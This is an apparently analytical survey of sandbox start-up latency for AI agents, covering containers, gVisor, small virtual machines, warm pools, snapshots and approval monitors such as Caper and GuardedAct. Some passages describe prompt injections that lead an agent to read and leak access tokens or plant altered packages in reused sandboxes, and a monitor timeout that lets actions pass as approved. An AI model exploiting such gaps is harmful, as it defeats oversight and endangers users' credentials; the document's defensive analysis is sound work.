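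The machine also needs the sandbox's image, a package of files that includes the programming language and its libraries. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a start on a machine that had none of the image stored. The image included three Python packages, one of which was PyTorch, a large machine-learning library. The sandbox was ready after 17.4 seconds. Downloading and unpacking the layer with the packages took 15.0 seconds of that, and starting the container and importing the packages took 2.1 seconds.

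Cold starts can therefore have their own fast and slow paths. If the image is already on the machine for 90% of cold starts, which take 2.1 seconds, and the other 10% take 17.4 seconds, the mean cold start is 3.6 seconds and P95 is 17.4 seconds.

Next, the system isolates the sandbox from the rest of the machine. For a container, the kernel (the core of the operating system) gives the new process its own view of files, processes and the network. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) attributes set-up delay to this work and notes that this work takes longer when many sandboxes start at once, because they compete for the processors.

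A container uses the host's kernel, which is already running, but a virtual machine has to boot its own. Firecracker, Amazon's open-source software for small virtual machines, boots them in the low hundreds of milliseconds, according to *Tracekit Box* (2026). Docker explains that small virtual machines start quickly because they have few virtual devices and skip the firmware stage of an ordinary computer's start-up. Settings also affect boot time. In a benchmark of a small project, thrashr888 cut Firecracker's from 961 to 110 ms, mostly by turning off the search for an old type of keyboard and mouse port.

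The language runtime then has to start and import the packages the code needs. When Sivaraman and colleagues imported the three packages one at a time from a large shared image, each took between 2.74 and 7.28 seconds. Compiling the packages into bytecode, the form Python executes, took more than half of that time. With bytecode compiled in advance, each import took between 1.00 and 2.80 seconds. Restoring a memory snapshot saved after the import took between 0.29 and 0.42 seconds.

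Some of this work can come later in the session. In 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues studied, the agent imported new packages after its first turn. The sandbox is already running by then, so the call would count as warm in a latency report even if it waits several seconds for a package.

Finally, the agent's software has to connect to the sandbox. *Orchard* (2026) describes a system that places a small web server in each sandbox. Kubernetes, the software that manages the containers, treats a sandbox as ready only once this server answers a health check. If the check ran once a second, a sandbox that had finished starting would go unused for an average of half a second.

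An agent that gets a new sandbox for every tool call can repeat most of these steps each time. *SpecBox* (2026) reports that the resulting delay takes seconds per call and accumulates over a session.

### Containers, gVisor and small virtual machines

Containers start quickly partly because they share the host's kernel, but sharing it is also their main weakness. *Aquifer* (Hu, Li and Yang, 2026) points out that a single kernel vulnerability can compromise every customer on the same server.

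gVisor reduces this risk by putting a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the code and the host. This second kernel handles most system calls, the requests a program makes to an operating system, so an attacker can reach less of the host's kernel. The host still handles some of them. For this reason, *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation as weaker than that of Kata Containers, which run each container in a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

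The start-up figures below are approximate. The general ranges come from *Agent Sandboxing*, an online guide, and the product figures are vendors' claims collected by LogRocket. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a lighter option that relies only on restrictions built into the host's kernel.

| Isolation | What separates the code from the host | Start-up time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel restrictions alone | The host's kernel blocks forbidden operations | Under 10 ms |
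| Container | The host's kernel hides other files, processes and networks | Under 100 ms |
| gVisor | A second kernel handles most system calls | Under 100 ms; under 1 s for Google's Agent Sandbox |
| Small virtual machine | The code has its own kernel, and the processor enforces the boundary | 100–500 ms; 1–3 s to clone one in CodeSandbox |

A 100 ms start triples the total time of a 50 ms Python call, which is why *Sandlock* aims for less than 10 ms. If a sandbox has to spend 15 seconds downloading packages, choosing a container over a small virtual machine saves very little time. A designer who needs the virtual machine's stronger isolation can often save more time by keeping images on the host machines than by switching to containers.

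*The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways to run coding agents. A commercial hosted sandbox had the shortest median cold start, followed by a single container, containers managed by Kubernetes, and full-size cloud virtual machines. The slowest took up to 110 times as long as the fastest. The systems weren't tuned with measures such as fetching images in advance. All five authors work for Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes.

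On a heavier task, which included copying a code repository and running tests, the ratio fell to about 1.9. The ratio can fall even if the virtual machine starts no faster. Suppose one system starts in 0.2 seconds and another in 22. Adding 24 seconds of identical work to both gives totals of 24.2 and 46 seconds, a ratio of 1.9, but the user of the slower system still waits 21.8 seconds longer.

Isolation can also slow code down after it starts. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 ms to each new network connection and 20 to 40% to sequential file reads in a healthcare company's agents. Maiti considers this acceptable because the agents spend most of their time waiting for model calls of 500 to 3,000 ms. But a job that spends a minute reading files sequentially could take 12 to 24 seconds longer. gVisor is still practical at a very large scale. *Scaling Agentic-RL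 Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) reports that Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents. Tencent first ran more than 74,000 side-by-side comparisons with plain containers and fixed problems that real workloads exposed.

### AgentBox: a few hundred milliseconds per tool server

Many agents reach files, websites and databases through tool servers, small programs that follow the Model Context Protocol standard. These servers often run with all the permissions of the user's account. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each server come with a list of the permissions it needs. Its enforcement software, AgentBox, runs the server in a Docker container that grants only those permissions.

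They timed five servers with and without AgentBox, on a Mac laptop and on a virtual machine running Debian Linux. All times are means of five runs, in milliseconds:

| Server | macOS: normal start | macOS: added by AgentBox | Debian: normal start | Debian: added by AgentBox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SSH key demo | 157 | 203 | 176 | 433 |
| Google Maps | 79 | 158 | 76 | 319 |
| Weather | 554 | 89 | 620 | 236 |
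| Time | 342 | 160 | 495 | 181 |
| WeChat | 567 | 321 | 679 | 276 |

The sandbox adds an average of 186 ms to startup time on macOS and 289 ms on Debian. The relative increase is largest for the Google Maps server on Debian, which takes about five times as long to start in the sandbox as it does normally.

Once a server is running, AgentBox adds an average of 0.6 ms per operation on macOS and 0.29 ms on Debian. Bühler and colleagues measured this by repeating four common operations, such as reading a file or fetching a web page, 1,000 times each. At 0.29 ms each, a server on Debian would have to perform about 1,000 operations before the running overhead matched the start-up overhead. The paper's introduction reports an average overhead of 0.6 ms, which leaves out the start-up and therefore nearly all of the delay in a typical session.

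Bühler and colleagues call the start-up overhead "negligible in practice". They argue that a tool server usually starts once and stays active for the whole session, that each model call takes orders of magnitude longer, and that an agent can start several servers in parallel. Their conclusion is reasonable for a long session. If an agent makes 20 model calls of 2 seconds each, 289 ms adds 0.7% to the total model time.

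The argument is weaker for short sessions. Maiti's model calls of 500 to 3,000 ms are only about two to ten times as long as AgentBox's average start-up overhead on Debian. If a user's question needs a single 500 ms model call and the server has to start first, the sandbox makes the wait 58% longer than the model call alone. Starting a new server for each of 20 tool calls would add 5.8 seconds.

The measurements also exclude the time to download and install packages, "to ensure fairness". This makes sense for measuring the delay the container itself adds. But AgentBox installs each server's package inside the container before it restricts the network, whereas a server outside the sandbox can reuse a copy already on the computer. Unless the operator saves the installed package for later starts, users could wait for a new installation each time, which could take much longer than 289 ms, depending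 on the package.

Five runs are also too few to reveal a slow tail. If one start in 50 took 5 seconds, five runs would have a 90% chance of missing it. The results therefore support describing the overhead as "negligible" for a long session with packages already installed, but not for servers that start on demand.

### CARE and Caper: judging a command by its effects

Some monitors use a sandbox to reach their verdict, so they do sandbox work even when the agent's own environment is already running. One example is Caper, an approval system for coding agents. It is easy to confuse with CARE, an older system that applies fixed rules to a command's text and asks a language model about ambiguous cases. CARE decides whether to allow the command without running it first.

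The text of a command may not show what the command will do. For example, "make clean" usually deletes temporary files, but a project can define it to delete source code instead. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, therefore designed Caper to run each command before deciding:

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's container.
2. It runs the command in the container with the network disabled, records the system calls, and holds back the output.
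3. It condenses the record into a short report of the command's effects, such as changed files and attempted connections.
4. A language model compares these effects with the user's request.
5. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the changes and releases the output. If not, it deletes the container and starts a new one from the snapshot.

The sandbox work takes about 0.5 seconds for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one. An allowed command runs only once, because Caper keeps the result of the trial. A blocked command takes longer because Caper has to start a replacement container.

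The language model accounts for most of the wait. Approval takes a median of 3.2 seconds, with a P95 of 6.4 seconds. Without the report of effects, the same model's median is almost unchanged at 3.3 seconds, but its P95 rises to 11.4 seconds. The trial run seems to shorten the tail, perhaps because the model has less to infer when it is given the effects.

Caper also prevented much more harm than CARE. In one set of tests, the agent caused harm in 6.7% of tasks with Caper, 15.0% with CARE and 19.7% with no approval system. In another, where tools contained hidden harmful code, the figures were 7.8%, 69.6% and 71.6%. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions of those tasks.

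Caper checks every command, so its sandbox overhead grows with the number of commands in a task. If an agent runs 20 commands and Caper allows them all, the sandbox work adds 10 seconds. A 2-second cold start at the beginning of the same task would add a fifth as much. Keeping the container running would not reduce the 10 seconds.

### GuardedAct: rehearsing a repair

Online services often consist of many small programs that depend on one another, so a repair to one can break others. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents GuardedAct, which tests repairs proposed by a language model in a simplified replica of the service. The replica replays recent measurements, applies the repair and simulates 60 seconds of its effects on the other programs. GuardedAct then carries out low-risk repairs automatically and sends the others to a human operator.

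The trial takes an average of 8.2 seconds per repair. The service took an average of 61.4 seconds to recover with GuardedAct, compared with 52.6 seconds when the same language model chose from the same types of repair without a trial. With GuardedAct, repairs damaged 5.2% of previously healthy programs, down from 14.2%.

Cai and colleagues argue that 8.2 seconds is short compared with the time needed to recover from a bad repair, but too long for a service that must recover within a second. Their comparison may leave out the longer delay of human review. GuardedAct sent 35% of repairs to a human. If each review took five minutes, reviews would add 105 seconds to the average recovery time, which was only 61.4 seconds.

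It isn't clear how much of the 8.2 seconds goes on creating the replica and how much on the simulation. Keeping a replica ready would remove only the first part. The three systems therefore need different remedies:

| System | When the sandbox adds delay | Delay | Would a running sandbox avoid it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentBox | When a tool server starts | 89–433 ms | Yes |
| Caper | At every command | 0.5 s if allowed, 1.5 s if blocked | No, except perhaps for the replacement container |
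| GuardedAct | At every proposed repair | 8.2 s on average | Only the time to create the replica |

Counting all of these delays as cold starts would overstate how much time an operator could save with warm pools, which keep spare sandboxes running.

### Rare cold starts in long sessions

The cold-start rate is the share of calls that have to wait for a new sandbox. Suppose a warm call takes 50 ms and a cold one 2,050 ms. By the two-path rule, the mean is 50 ms plus 2,000 ms times the cold-start rate. If each call is equally likely to be cold, independently of the others, the results are:

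| Cold-start rate | Mean | P95 | P99 | 20-call sessions with a cold start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8% | 66 ms | 50 ms | 50 ms | 15% |
| 3% | 110 ms | 50 ms | 2,050 ms | 46% |
| 6% | 170 ms | 2,050 ms | 2,050 ms | 71% |

At a rate of 0.8%, even P99 shows no sign of cold starts, yet about one session in seven has a 2-second delay.

In practice, cold starts are not independent, because many systems create one sandbox at the start of a session and keep it until the end. If every session has 20 calls, exactly 5% of calls are cold. The mean is then 150 ms and P95 is still 50 ms, although every user waits for a cold start. With 200 calls per session, only 0.5% of calls are cold, so P99 is also 50 ms, but each user's first wait is just as long.

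An operator can avoid this problem by reporting the first call of each session separately. A user who has just asked a question cares most about the time to the first result, while the later calls determine how long the task takes.

### How long to keep an idle sandbox

The simplest way to reduce cold starts is to leave a sandbox running for a while after each call, in case another follows. This period is called the keep-alive time. If one sandbox serves all the calls, a call causes a cold start when the gap since the previous call is longer than the keep-alive time.

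Pandey and Küpper (2026), in *Adaptive Warm-State Retention for Serverless Cold-Start Mitigation*, tested several keep-alive times on a small serverless platform. They used two functions, one light and one with an artificial 3-second delay whenever it started cold. Each received the same number of calls, in steady, bursty and more realistic patterns. The adaptive method in the last row chooses among keep-alive times of 10, 20 and 60 seconds according to the traffic:

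| Keep-alive time | Cold-start rate | Mean, both functions | P95, light function | P95, slow-starting function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | 63% | 1,252 ms | 529 ms | 3,565 ms |
| 10 s | 12.3% | about 260 ms | 382 ms | 3,507 ms |
| 60 s | 1.0% | 40 ms | 22 ms | 35 ms |
| Adaptive | 3.0% | 79 ms | 22 ms | 35 ms |

Raising the keep-alive time from 0 to 10 seconds cut mean latency by almost 80%, but the slow-starting function's P95 fell by less than 2% because far more than 5% of its calls still triggered a cold start. At 60 seconds, fewer than 5% did, and P95 fell a hundredfold.

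With both functions combined, P95 was above 3,400 ms at keep-alive times of 0 and 10 seconds. Most of that was the artificial delay, since creating the container took only 0.2 seconds on average. The combined P95 also depends on the share of calls that go to each function. With the 10-second keep-alive, the slow-starting function received half the traffic, and its cold calls made up about 6% of all calls. If it had received less than 41% of the traffic, its cold calls would have been under 5%, and the combined P95 would have been several hundred milliseconds.

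Pandey and Küpper conclude that the adaptive method matches the 60-second setting on tail latency, with about 13% less time spent keeping sandboxes running. This is true at P95, but 3.0% of calls are cold starts, so the slow-starting function's P99 must be above 3 seconds. If cold starts are independent, a user who makes 20 calls to that function has about a 46% chance of at least one such delay.

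The best keep-alive time depends on the gaps between calls. In the bursty pattern, five calls came in quick succession, then paused for 25 seconds. With a 10-second keep-alive time, the first call of each burst was cold, or 20% of all calls. A 60-second keep-alive time kept the sandbox warm through the pause. An agent's tool calls can follow a similar pattern, with gaps of a few seconds while the model generates the next step and several minutes while the user reads the answer. A 60-second keep-alive time would cover only the shorter gaps.

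The test used short gaps between calls to save time. Pandey and Küpper calculate that with more realistic gaps, a keep-alive time of one minute would leave 18% of calls cold, and 15 minutes would leave about 1%. Longer keep-alive times use more memory, because idle sandboxes still occupy it. In the test, raising the keep-alive time from 10 to 60 seconds more than doubled the total time sandboxes stayed running.

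Cloud providers commonly keep idle sandboxes for 10 minutes, according to Hu and colleagues. In traffic from Microsoft's Azure Functions, they found that 80% of sandboxes received at most 16 calls before going idle. If the first of 16 calls is cold, 6.25% of calls are cold starts, so even with a 10-minute keep-alive, the P95 latency for these sandboxes is that of a cold start. The other 20% may serve most of the platform's traffic, in which case the overall P95 could still be that of a warm call.

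## Anthropic's Managed Agents: taking sandbox start-up out of the user's wait

Keeping an idle sandbox running doesn't shorten the wait on a session's first call, when no sandbox exists yet. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company reduced this wait in its hosted service for long agent tasks, mainly by changing when the sandbox starts rather than how fast it starts.

### Moving the control loop out of the container

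An agent in Managed Agents has three parts. The session is a log of everything that has happened. The harness is the control loop that calls Anthropic's language model, Claude, and passes on its tool calls. The sandbox is the container where Claude runs code and edits files.

In the first design, all three shared one container, so every session had to copy the code repository, boot the software and fetch pending events from Anthropic's servers before Claude could start. Users waited for these steps even when their question needed no code.

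Anthropic then moved the harness and the log out of the container. The harness now treats the container as another tool that takes text and returns text, and creates a container only when Claude needs one. The model can start as soon as the harness has loaded the pending events. A crashed container no longer ends the session. Claude receives an error from the tool call and can retry in a new container, though the user then waits for that container to start.

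### Why the tail fell further than the median

Anthropic reports that the median time to first token fell by roughly 60% and P95 by over 90%. If the old median was m and the old P95 was q, the new median is about 0.4m and the new P95 is below 0.1q. The new ratio of P95 to median is therefore less than

0.1q / 0.4m = 0.25 × q/m,

or about a quarter of the old ratio.

The two percentages also imply that the old P95 was more than about four times the old median. The new P95 can't be lower than the new median, so 10% of the old P95 must be more than 40% of the old median. P95 therefore fell by more than 3.6 times the old median, which is at least six times as many seconds as the median fell.

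A constant start-up time could not have produced this pattern, because subtracting the same number of seconds from every wait shortens the long waits by a smaller percentage. If start-up always took 3 seconds, and the model then took 2 seconds at the median and 4 at P95, removing start-up would cut the median wait from 5 to 2 seconds (60%) but the P95 wait only from 7 to 4 seconds (43%).

For P95 to fall by 90%, start-up must have had a slow tail of its own. Here is an example in which the model always takes 2 seconds, while start-up takes 3 seconds in 90% of sessions and 28 seconds in the other 10%:

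| Time to first token | Median | P95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Container starts first | 5 s | 30 s |
| Model starts first | 2 s | 2 s |
| Reduction | 60% | 93% |

A very large repository, an image missing from the machine or many containers starting at once could each cause such a tail. Anthropic doesn't say which did.

### The wait at the first tool call

Anthropic gives no times in seconds, no number of sessions and no P99. A 60% cut could mean 5 seconds reduced to 2, which users would notice, or 0.5 seconds reduced to 0.2. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) repeats the percentages and attributes them to the company's own testing, but doesn't describe the tests.

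More importantly, time to first token ends when text appears, so it excludes any later wait for a container at the first tool call. If 60% of the sessions in the example run code and create their container at that call, 6% of all sessions still wait 28 seconds for it. The P95 sandbox wait is then 28 seconds, although the P95 time to first token is only 2 seconds.

Anthropic's two accounts differ on when the container starts. In the first, the harness creates it through a tool call. In the second, it starts in parallel while Claude reasons, and is ready by the time the agent needs it. If start-up takes S, and Claude makes its first tool call R after start-up begins, the remaining wait is

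max(S − R, 0).

With R = 5 seconds, a 3-second start disappears completely, but a 28-second start still causes a 23-second wait.

Anthropic also says sessions that never run a tool skip the container. To do this and still start containers early, the service would have to predict which sessions will run code, and Anthropic doesn't explain how. The median and P95 time to the first tool result would show how much of the cold start users still experience. The same measurement would be useful for returning users, because Anthropic saves a container's state when its session goes idle and has to restore it later.

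### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

The new design is also more secure. In the old one, code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the access tokens for outside services. An attacker only had to use a prompt injection to get Claude to read its own environment, and could then use the tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions.

Anthropic keeps tokens for custom tools in a vault outside the sandbox. A proxy fetches the right token and calls the outside service, so neither the harness nor the generated code receives the token. Limiting each token's permissions instead would have meant guessing what an increasingly capable model can't do with a limited token.

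For Git, Anthropic originally used the repository's token to copy the code during start-up and connected the token to the local Git settings. If those settings stored the token in Git's ordinary configuration file, code in the sandbox could have read it. In the 2026 account, the vault also holds tokens for GitHub repositories.

The vault prevents token theft, but a prompt injection can still make the agent misuse a tool it has permission to call, so a guardrail has to check the call.

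### Pools of ready sandboxes

Another way to shorten the first tool call is to start sandboxes before anyone asks for them. Google Cloud's controller keeps a pool of sandboxes ready and assigns one when a request arrives. Google Cloud says that each cluster can allocate 300 sandboxes a second and that 90% of allocations finish within 200 ms. The other 10% could still take as long as a full cold start.

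A pool ties up a lot of hardware because it has to cover bursts as well as average demand. In one training campaign in *Sandman*, requests averaged 1.8 a second but reached 132 in a single second. Covering that peak would take 132 ready sandboxes. By Little's law, each would sit idle for an average of 132 / 1.8 = 73 seconds before use. At Sandman's usual sandbox size, the pool would reserve 264 virtual processors and about a terabyte of memory.

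Even that might not be enough, because a ready sandbox can serve only requests for its own image, and each training run used between 24 and 88 images. Sandman therefore creates sandboxes on demand by default and offers the pool as an option. Google lowers the cost by refilling its pool from suspended virtual machines, which are cheaper to keep than running ones.

An operator can also return used sandboxes to the pool. *Firepool* (Goyal, Jha and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn does this for agents and training jobs that need GPUs. A new GPU sandbox takes a median of 22 seconds to start even when the image is already on the machine. Reuse cut the P90 start time to 3.5 seconds, from 59.1 seconds in a test where the system had to retire the sandbox after every job.

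During a 14-hour peak period, Firepool served 94.7% of 3,206 requests without creating a sandbox. The other 5.3% is just over the two-path rule's 5% threshold, so P95 for obtaining a sandbox was probably around 20 seconds or more. One pool served 98.6% of its requests without creating a sandbox, so its P95 was on the fast path and its P99 on the slow path. These estimates exclude time spent waiting for a user's GPU quota, which Goyal and colleagues identify as the main delay during bursts.

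Firepool can't reuse a sandbox when the next job comes from a different user, so it keeps up to three standby sandboxes on the same GPU. They use no GPU memory until needed, and one takes over as soon as the current job ends. This cut the handover from 51 seconds to 0.94 seconds. In a three-hour burst, 222 jobs had no idle sandbox available. Standbys served 187 of them, and the other 35 needed new sandboxes.

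Reuse still leaves some GPUs idle between jobs. In local tests and simulations, Goyal and colleagues set the keep-alive time to match the pauses between an agent's jobs. The pool then held about half as much capacity as an always-on pool and gave the same latency benefit.

### What an earlier session leaves behind

A reused sandbox may contain traces of its previous job. *SWE-Hub* (2026), on automated programming tasks, warns that old build products, modified lockfiles (lists of exact package versions) and cached packages can silently corrupt test results. Open documents cause the same problem for agents that operate a desktop. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026) requires that no document buffer or file handle survive into the next session with stale contents.

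Sandman reuses sandboxes for grading code. Its developers found that Git's reset and clean commands do not restore the whole environment, so they also record a baseline of the repository, installed packages, system and home directories, and running processes. After each use, Sandman restores this state or deletes the sandbox. It also retires a sandbox after eight uses, or sooner if its verdict contradicts an earlier one. These limits are useful because comparing a sandbox with its baseline can't reveal changes outside what the baseline covers.

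An attacker could leave something behind, such as an altered package for the next session to import. Goyal and colleagues reduce this risk by reusing a sandbox only for the user or program that used it last. Between jobs, Firepool ends every process, confirms that none are still running, and clears the job's code and shared memory. If it can't confirm a clean reset, it deletes the sandbox.

Packages that a job installs still remain in the sandbox until it is retired, and the first job of a user's next session may run in the old sandbox to avoid a wait. If a prompt injection altered a package in the earlier session, that job could use the altered package. Users can prevent this by requesting single-use sandboxes, but each job may then have to wait for a new one.

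### Readie: copying a prepared memory state

A memory snapshot gives each user a fresh copy of a prepared sandbox, so nothing from an earlier user's job carries over. Restoring a snapshot is fast if it contains the packages the code needs, but an operator can't predict every combination. In tests by Sivaraman and colleagues, storing a separate snapshot for each combination took 1,308 snapshots and 279 GB.

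Their system, Readie, uses a small set of shared snapshots instead. For each request, it estimates the start-up time with each snapshot as

0.32 s + 0.0031 s × (snapshot size in MB) + (time to import the missing packages),

and picks the fastest. To decide which snapshots to store, an algorithm uses about 15,000 example scripts to find a set with a low total start-up time. With a 10 GB limit, it chose 33.

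Minimizing total time can increase tail latency. Suppose a package is 100 MB and takes 5 seconds to import. Including it in a snapshot adds 0.31 seconds to every request, so it reduces total time only if more than 6.2% of requests need the package. If 5.5% do, the algorithm leaves it out. More than 5% of requests then have to import it, so P95 includes the 5-second import.

Readie's measured tail also grew faster than its mean on unfamiliar code:

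| Scripts | Mean start-up | P95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar to the examples used for planning | 0.77 s | 1.57 s |
| Generated separately, without knowledge of the examples | 1.86 s | 7.07 s |

The mean more than doubled, and P95 rose four and a half times. Readie was still much faster on average than one large image containing nearly all the packages, which took about 4.9 seconds on the familiar scripts and 6.1 seconds on the others.

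Sivaraman and colleagues also replayed code that an agent had written for 1,084 data-analysis tasks. Total start-up time fell from 1.23 hours to 0.14, and start-up and running time combined fell from 4.40 hours to 3.35. The replay didn't include the time the model takes to generate output, so a user of a live agent would see a smaller percentage gain.

A shared snapshot can also change how code behaves. Some Python packages modify other packages when imported. If the snapshot contains such a package, a script runs with the modified versions even if it doesn't import that package itself. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest leaving these packages out of the snapshot and importing them only when a request needs them, which makes those requests slower.

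### SpecBox: starting the sandbox while the model writes

SpecBox predicts which sandbox the agent will need before the model finishes its tool call. One method searches the model's output for words associated with each tool, and another compares the output with descriptions of the tools. SpecBox also uses records of past sessions. For example, agents often use a document reader after searching for papers, so SpecBox can start the document reader's sandbox while the search is still running.

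In *SpecBox*'s tests, most sandboxes took 2 to 4 seconds to start. At 20 requests a second, P99 for a whole session was 88.7 seconds with SpecBox and 257.2 seconds when sandboxes started on demand. Early starts account for only part of this gain, because SpecBox also reuses earlier tool results and transfers large files faster. A separate test of the predictions from past sessions gives a clearer comparison, with an average wait by the tenth turn of 97 ms with the predictions and 583 ms without them.

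Peak memory use was 49.4 GiB, compared with 40.4 for starting on demand and 80.6 for keeping every sandbox ready. SpecBox therefore needed 22% more memory than the cheapest option and 39% less than the most expensive. (The paper's headline saving is 45.9%, which doesn't match these peaks.)

Wrong guesses use some of the additional memory. SpecBox started the wrong sandbox in 20 of 100 runs when it needed only one matching keyword. Requiring two keywords reduced this to 5, and requiring three reduced it to 3. But waiting for the third keyword delayed the start, so the average wait rose from 323 to 622 ms.

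The same trade-off appears in how SpecBox combines its two methods of reading the model's output:

| When SpecBox starts a sandbox | Average wait | Cold starts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Either method suggests it | 124 ms | 5% |
| Both methods suggest it | 394 ms | 0% |
| A weighted score passes a threshold | 1,308 ms | 45% |

SpecBox uses the first rule because it has the lowest average. If cold starts account for nearly all of that average, each one takes about 124 / 0.05 = 2,480 ms, which fits the usual start-up times. P99 would then be about 2.5 seconds or more. Waiting for both methods tripled the average but avoided every cold start in the test, so it may have a lower P99. The paper doesn't report percentiles for these rules.

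SpecBox discards the sandboxes it doesn't use. A wrong guess wastes memory and processor time but doesn't let the agent do anything, because the sandbox runs no action until the agent makes the call. For the same reason, an operator could safely start a sandbox while a guardrail is still checking the call. With a 0.6-second check and a 2-second start, the agent would wait 2 seconds instead of 2.6.

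### DeltaBox: going back without starting again

Some agents try several approaches to a task and return to an earlier point when one fails. Doing this by starting a new sandbox and repeating the earlier steps can take many seconds. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox that saves its state after each step and can return to any saved state.

DeltaBox saves only what has changed. For files, it freezes the current layer of changes and puts a new, empty layer on top. For the running program, it keeps a frozen copy that shares unchanged memory with the original. To return to a saved state, it switches to the older file layers and makes a new working copy of the frozen program.

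Dong and colleagues compared DeltaBox with two systems that save and restore whole virtual machines, using agents that searched for fixes to software bugs:

| System | Mean time to save | Mean time to go back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |

On average, a search saved its state 26.4 times and went back to a saved state 27.8 times. With E2B, this adds about 40 seconds. With DeltaBox, going back adds about 0.05 seconds in total, and the agent doesn't wait for the saves because they happen while the model is generating its next step. DeltaBox doesn't shorten the first cold start, and the paper reports no percentiles for these operations.

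The frozen programs take up memory, and without a limit, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 saves. DeltaBox can delete some of the frozen programs and restore the program from a file instead, which takes 9.29 ms on average. It also uses this slower method when a program has several threads or child processes running at the time of the save.

Fast rollback would also suit monitors such as Caper, which tries out each command and undoes the ones it blocks. But DeltaBox's rollback is not designed to contain an attack. It restores only the agent's program and the files in the task's repository, so any changes a blocked command made to other files or the operating system's kernel would remain. DeltaBox also can't undo a database write or a sent email, so a monitor would have to block network access while it tries out a command, as Caper does.

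## Seven serverless platforms: slow requests that are not cold starts

*Tremulant* (Gustafsson, Schirmer and Bermbach, 2026) tested seven commercial serverless platforms and found that on most of them, the very slowest calls went mainly to instances that were already running. Researchers have mostly assumed that cold starts cause the slow tail on serverless platforms. Pools, snapshots and early starts can remove the tail only if that is true.

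### Several million calls to empty functions

The data come from *New Kids* (Schirmer, Wiegand and colleagues, 2026), which tested functions on AWS Lambda, Google Cloud Run Functions, Oracle Cloud Infrastructure Functions, Fly.io, Cloudflare Workers, Deno Deploy and Fastly Edge Compute. For 53 days from November 2025, each function was called every 3 seconds for one minute out of every five. The functions were empty, so customer code couldn't cause the delay. A variable in each instance's memory recorded whether that instance had already served a call, which separated warm calls from cold ones.

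As a baseline, Gustafsson and colleagues later put the same load on a small virtual machine that was always running. They used two measures:

- The tail factor is a latency percentile divided by the median, counting only warm calls. If the median is 10 ms and P99 is 50 ms, the tail factor at P99 is 5.
- The warm share is the fraction of calls at or above a percentile that were warm. If 60 of the 100 slowest calls were warm, their warm share is 60%.

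Fastly's functions keep no memory between calls, so every call looks cold. For Fastly alone, the tail factor therefore covers all calls.

### How slow a warm call can be

At P99.99, warm calls took between 6.5 and 947.5 times as long as the median, compared with 3.4 times for the virtual machine. The table shows the two extremes, Deno Deploy and the baseline, with some values calculated from the published ratios:

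| Warm calls | Median | P99.99 | Tail factor at P99.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virtual machine | 29 ms | 100 ms | 3.4 |
| Google | 42 ms | 275 ms | 6.5 |
| Deno Deploy | 9 ms | 3,800 ms | 424 |
| Fly.io | 7 ms | 6,514 ms | 947.5 |

Fly.io's typical call was about four times as fast as the virtual machine's, but its P99.99 was 65 times as long.

Deno Deploy's tail factor was 5.4 at P95, 5.9 at P99 and 138 at P99.9, or roughly 49, 53 and 1,250 ms. By the two-path rule, this pattern suggests at least two separate causes. One adds about 40 ms to more than 5% of warm calls, and another, visible only beyond P99, adds more than a second to between 0.1% and 1% of them.

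If a company ran the outside monitor for a Copilot Studio agent on Deno Deploy, at least one warm call in a thousand would exceed Copilot Studio's one-second limit, even if the monitor itself took no time. The agent would treat those actions as approved.

A high tail factor can partly reflect a fast median. If every Fly.io call also ran 500 ms of code, the factor at P99.99 would fall from 947.5 to about 14, although the slow calls would still take about 6.5 seconds longer than the median. A slow platform can also have a low factor. In data from 2020, IBM's former serverless platform had a factor of 5.6 at P99.99, but its median was 3.5 seconds and its P99.99 was 19.7 seconds.

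The P99.99 figures also depend on few calls. Deno Deploy and Cloudflare each had fewer than 30 warm calls at or beyond that point, and no platform had more than 192 per processor type. At 20 calls every five minutes for 11 days, the virtual machine baseline would have about 63,000 calls, so its P99.99 would depend on about six unless Gustafsson and colleagues ran several such streams. The comparison is much more reliable at lower percentiles. The virtual machine's P99 was less than 20% above its median, a margin that every serverless platform had already exceeded at P95.

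### Why warm calls take over at the top

Cold starts still account for much of the tail at less extreme percentiles. At P99.9, they made up at least half of the slow calls in six of the nine combinations of platform and processor. At P99.99, more than half of the slow calls were warm on five of the six platforms where the measure works.

This can happen when cold starts are consistently slow but a few warm calls are even slower. On Lambda, 0.2% of calls were cold, so cold starts could have made up all of the slowest 0.1%. In a separate test by Schirmer and colleagues, Lambda's median cold start took 270 to 295 ms, with a standard deviation of 30 to 45 ms. A warm call that stalls for half a second is therefore slower than nearly all cold starts.

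Suppose 1% of calls are cold and take 300 ms, 0.02% are warm but stall for 2 seconds, and the rest take 10 ms:

| | P99 | P99.9 | P99.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latency | 300 ms | 300 ms | 2,000 ms |
| Warm share | 2% | 20% | 100% |
| Latency with no cold starts | 10 ms | 10 ms | 2,000 ms |

An operator who eliminated every cold start would cut P99 and P99.9 thirtyfold, but P99.99 would not change.

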